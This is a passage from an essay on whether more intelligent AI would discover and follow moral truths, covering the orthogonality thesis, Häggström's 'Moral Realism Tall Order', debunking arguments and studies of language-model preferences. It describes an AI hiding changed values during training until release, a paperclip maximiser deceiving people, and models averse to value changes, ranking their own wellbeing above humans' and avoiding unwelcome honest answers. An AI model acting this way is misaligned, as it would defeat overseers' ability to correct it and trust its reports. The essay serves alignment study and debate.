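6. So a sufficiently intelligent mind would not turn everything into paperclips.

The first five steps may all be right, but the last one replaces "rational" with "intelligent". The man already knows everything relevant, so thinking faster would teach him nothing new. If he can be clever and well informed and still want the wrong thing, a machine can too. Parfit used the case to attack the view that our reasons come from our desires, and the attack works only if the man's strange preference could survive full information. The case therefore supports the orthogonality thesis as well as moral realism.

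If we defined intelligence to include having sensible aims, we couldn't call a machine intelligent until we had checked its aims. A machine that was merely brilliant at planning would be just as dangerous as before.

Defenders of the argument answer that the ability to reason about one subject isn't separate from the ability to reason about others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that an AI bent on making paperclips would have to master moral philosophy to deceive us, yet never use it to question its own aim. He grants that this is possible but denies that it is obvious. People sometimes reason their way out of desires that evolution gave them, such as the desire for revenge.

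When people revise their aims, though, they usually rely on something else they care about. Someone might give up revenge because she also values fairness, but a machine with a single aim has nothing else to appeal to. Real AIs probably have a jumble of aims, since engineers train them rather than writing their goals by hand. They may therefore revise their aims as they reflect, but many sets of aims are consistent, and nothing guarantees that they will arrive at the right one.

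### What the optimist needs

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for worrying about AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict that a superintelligence would escape our control, they mean general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do. The orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. They argue that a machine that surpassed us at everything would also surpass us at ethics, so it could question its goal. They consider four reasons it might still pursue that goal: it might be unable to reflect on it, be unwilling to, never revise it, or revise it but not act on the new one.

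In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal, because it can do whatever we can, and that it would act on any goal it adopted, because an AI's goal just is what it acts towards. He leaves open how often it would reflect, but he mainly argues that it would hardly ever revise its goal. If someone asks a paperclip maximiser whether it should preserve ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Its only standard is the number of paperclips, and switching would normally mean fewer of them.

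There are exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

The same reasoning can protect good values. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) imagines a pill that would stop us caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward, and Sekatskaya hopes that an AI with a moral sense would likewise refuse to delete that sense. But a mind that keeps its values because it judges every change by them will keep bad values just as firmly.

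Müller and Cannon also find it arbitrary to suppose that a Go-playing AI could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström answers that a clever machine can consider a claim without accepting it. For example, it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese and will conclude that it isn't. Likewise, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise that has no effect on the game isn't better than breaking it.

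He admits that this interpretation of "better" could be accused of taking subjectivism for granted. If the word has an objective meaning, the machine might change its goal after all, but only if three things are true. He calls them together the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

- **Realism:** there is an objectively true morality.
- **Cognitivism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is. (Philosophers usually use this word for the weaker view that moral judgments are beliefs.)
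- **Internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that has learned it will act on it.

Suppose realism has a 60% chance of being true, cognitivism has a 60% chance if realism is true, and internalism has a 60% chance if both of the others are. The chance that all three are true is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order, but thinks the chance that it is true should make us somewhat less worried about AI. He also concedes that his argument about the paperclip maximiser is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order rules out.

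Sekatskaya thinks that if moral truths are like mathematical ones, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs would come to agree about them. But she rejects anything like Häggström's internalism, because a free agent can recognise an obligation and ignore it, even though nobody can break a law of physics.

Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the point could come to rest almost anywhere, whereas if the Tall Order is true, it always ends up in the same place. Between these extremes, there might be a few resting places, and the AI's starting goal would determine which one it reached. Its designers would then have to find out which resting places were good and start the AI near one of those.

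### Goals that stop making sense

An AI might also lose its goal by learning more about the world, even if there are no moral truths to find. Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages kindness and churchgoing. Then it comes to understand the human brain completely and concludes that souls don't exist. He thinks the same could happen with other goals that make sense to us now, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

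The AI can't simply protect its goal, because nothing in its new picture of the world corresponds to the word "soul". Häggström's paperclip maximiser doesn't have this problem, since paperclips exist. So better knowledge can force a mind to give up an aim, which is part of what the optimist hoped for. But the AI can't work out what to do instead just from learning that there are no souls. It might look for the nearest thing to a soul, shut down, or go on filling churches as before.

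### Checking a moral discovery

Suppose an AI announces its discovery that we are morally obliged to turn every star into computers. We would want to know whether it had made a real discovery or malfunctioned.

In mathematics, we can often confirm that an AI's proof is valid without knowing how the AI found it. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. Many of them come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI has warned that the others could contain errors.

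Lean could also help in ethics by confirming, for example, that Arrhenius's four conditions on populations contradict one another. But it couldn't show which condition to give up, or whether the AI had derived its claim about stars from the right moral axioms.

*The Specification Trap* argues that if moral realism is true, giving an AI the right values becomes a problem of estimating moral facts that already exist. But we would have no way to know whether the AI had learned those facts or the biases of the people it learned from. We trust a thermometer at unfamiliar temperatures because we have tested it in melting ice and boiling water. The nearest equivalent in ethics would be to test the AI on our most confident moral judgments, and we would rightly distrust one that recommended torture for fun. However, this test is least useful when the AI's moral views are more accurate than ours. A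 slave-owning society that used it might have rejected an AI for condemning slavery.

If an AI argued for its moral views and careful people came to agree, their agreement would be poor evidence that those views are correct, because a superintelligence might be able to persuade them of anything.

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that we should say an AI has an ethics of its own, and not just the one its designers gave it, only if it works out moral principles for itself, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu thinks that current language models do none of this, and compares them to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by following rules that people had written. AlphaGo, by contrast, found moves in Go that professional players later studied and adopted.

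But the professionals had good reason to take AlphaGo's strange moves seriously, because it kept winning. A moral AI might invent equally original principles, and people might adopt them too, but there would be no final score to show that the new principles were better.

If Sinhababu is right about how we learn that pleasure is good, an AI without feelings might never find out, like the mind that wanted only to build staircases. It could still do a lot of damage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that an AI with the wrong goals would have to be conscious to be a threat.

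### Arguments that could change an AI's values

The optimist needs an AI whose values can change in response to moral arguments, but such an AI could also fall for bad ones. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine this risk for arguments like Street's, which try to undermine our values by pointing to their origin in evolution. They compare the effect to learning that someone once gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

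If a sweeping version of the argument is sound, an engineer cannot justify giving an AI any values. She might instead tell it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is. But that decision is itself a value judgment, so the argument undermines it too.

Giving up moral realism isn't enough to avoid the problem either. Suppose moral truth is whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection. Someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong might learn that this belief has an evolutionary origin, and that her idealised self would drop it for that reason. That would be evidence that the belief is false.

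Now suppose the engineer has somehow settled on the right values and only has to make sure that the AI keeps them. Dale and Saad find problems with each way she might deal with debunking arguments:

- **Hide the arguments from the AI.** Their premises are scattered throughout its training data, and a capable AI could work them out again. If it noticed the censorship, it might infer that the arguments were good.
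- **Train it to ignore them.** This is unlikely to work on a highly capable system, for much the same reasons.
- **Train it to accept them all.** It would soon give up values that we wanted it to keep.
- **Train it to accept only the good ones.** It might learn the wrong lesson. Having learned to drop a prejudice against animals because the prejudice comes from tribalism, it might stop valuing friends and family on the same grounds. It might also change its values during training and hide this until after its release.

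Dale and Saad prefer what they call a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views influence what the AI does. That would limit the damage from any one bad argument, but also how far the AI could follow a good one.

### Whether language models agree

If intelligence leads to moral truth, we might expect AIs to agree more about values as they become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found a trend of this kind. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and made them choose the one they preferred. From each model's choices they estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for every outcome, using this formula:

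P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ converts the gap between two outcomes into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 84%.

The more capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes produced circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The more capable models also had utilities more similar to one another's, including across model families.

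The models' preferences make it hard to see this as progress towards moral truth. One model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, made choices that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models were also more averse to having their values changed. If Häggström is right, we should expect this whether a model's goals are good or bad.

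Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models grow more alike because they learn from overlapping data. Companies train their models on many of the same books and websites, and a larger model can absorb the opinions in them more accurately. Larger models could therefore agree more with one another even where those opinions are wrong.

Some of the trend might come from models answering more consistently. Random variation in the answers makes two sets of preferences look less alike than they are. By the standard formula, the measured correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(r<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub>), where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the reliabilities of the two sets of answers. If the true correlation between two models stays at 0.8 while both reliabilities rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the measured correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.72, even though the models' underlying values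 are no more alike.

Choosing between descriptions also has no consequences for a model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models from ten providers start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer, from ten categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The correlation between two models' rankings of the categories was typically about 0.79. When the models chose between professional tasks from different industries, the typical correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs hardly agreed at all.

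When the models could write about anything, another model labelled 84% of their essays "contemplative". But when they had free time and a set of software tools, they did different things. Two drew mathematical patterns, for example, and another read astronomy news. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that models' stated values agree almost perfectly but that the models often behave differently.

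All 20 models shared two preferences that are awkward for anyone hoping to learn moral truths from an AI. They avoided questions that asked for an ethical judgment and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. When choosing between two otherwise similar questions, they picked the one where an honest answer would be unwelcome only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues had no access to versions of the models from before their final training, so they can't say which stage of training produced these preferences.

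Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences also motivate it. They first estimated how seven models ranked various outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities. The rankings were consistent enough to predict 94% of the choices not used to estimate them. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if it won. Other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

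| What differed between the two versions | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a real effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| Money for a harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when someone urged them to, but the prospect of an outcome they ranked highly made no clear difference. If a moral judgment worked like one of these rankings, a model could judge that an outcome was best and do nothing extra to bring it about. The last row complicates this, because the models did worse work for harmful causes. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that companies had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse work may reflect training more than moral insight. The models may also not have believed that any sponsor existed.

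A better test of the second premise would be to train several capable AIs on separate data containing as little moral opinion as possible and see whether they agreed. Even if they did, objective moral truth would not be the only possible explanation. Sekatskaya suggests that any social beings might adopt a rule against killing members of their own group, because groups without one tend to die out. AIs that had to cooperate could arrive at such a rule whether or not it was objectively true.

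### Building an AI to do what is right

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered giving an AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. This proposal doesn't depend on Häggström's internalism, because the AI would have the goal of acting morally before it discovered any moral truths. Bostrom added a fallback in case the first premise is false. If the AI concluded that there was probably no suitable moral truth, it would act on humanity's extrapolated volition instead, or shut itself down.

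The fallback doesn't help if the second premise fails, because an AI that is wrong about an existing moral truth will carry on with confidence. The designers also have to make "morally right" refer to the property they intend. If our "ought" has a rival "ought*", an AI that learned the phrase slightly differently could pursue the rival and sincerely report that it was doing right.

The plan could also go badly for us if it worked. Bostrom considers the possibility that only pleasure is good. The AI would then have strong moral reasons to turn all matter, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure. He suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and the AI converts the other hundred billion or so galaxies within reach. This would sacrifice only a small fraction of the possible pleasure, but an AI whose only goal was to do what was right would still refuse, because converting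 our galaxy too would produce more. The designers would have to build in the exception, knowing that it might be wrong. In a less demanding proposal, also from Bostrom, the AI would follow humanity's extrapolated volition except where doing so was morally impermissible.

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, has argued that designers shouldn't rely on moral truths, because their plan may fail disastrously if there are none. Designers who wrongly assume there are none may make the problem harder than it had to be, but a plan that works without moral truths can still succeed.

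We can work out how confident designers would have to be to rely on moral truths. Let p be the probability that such truths exist and the AI could find them, L the loss from relying on them when the AI can't find any, and M the loss from ignoring them when it could have found them. Relying on them is worthwhile only if pM > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(L + M). If L is nine times as large as M, designers should rely on moral truths only if they are more than 90% confident.

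A realist may answer that M could be enormous. If only a narrow range of futures is any good, an AI that faithfully followed mistaken human values could waste nearly everything that matters. If L and M are equal, the threshold falls to 50%. Bostrom's fallback would lower the threshold further by reducing L, but only if the AI can tell whether there are moral truths to find. Designers couldn't easily check its answer to that either.
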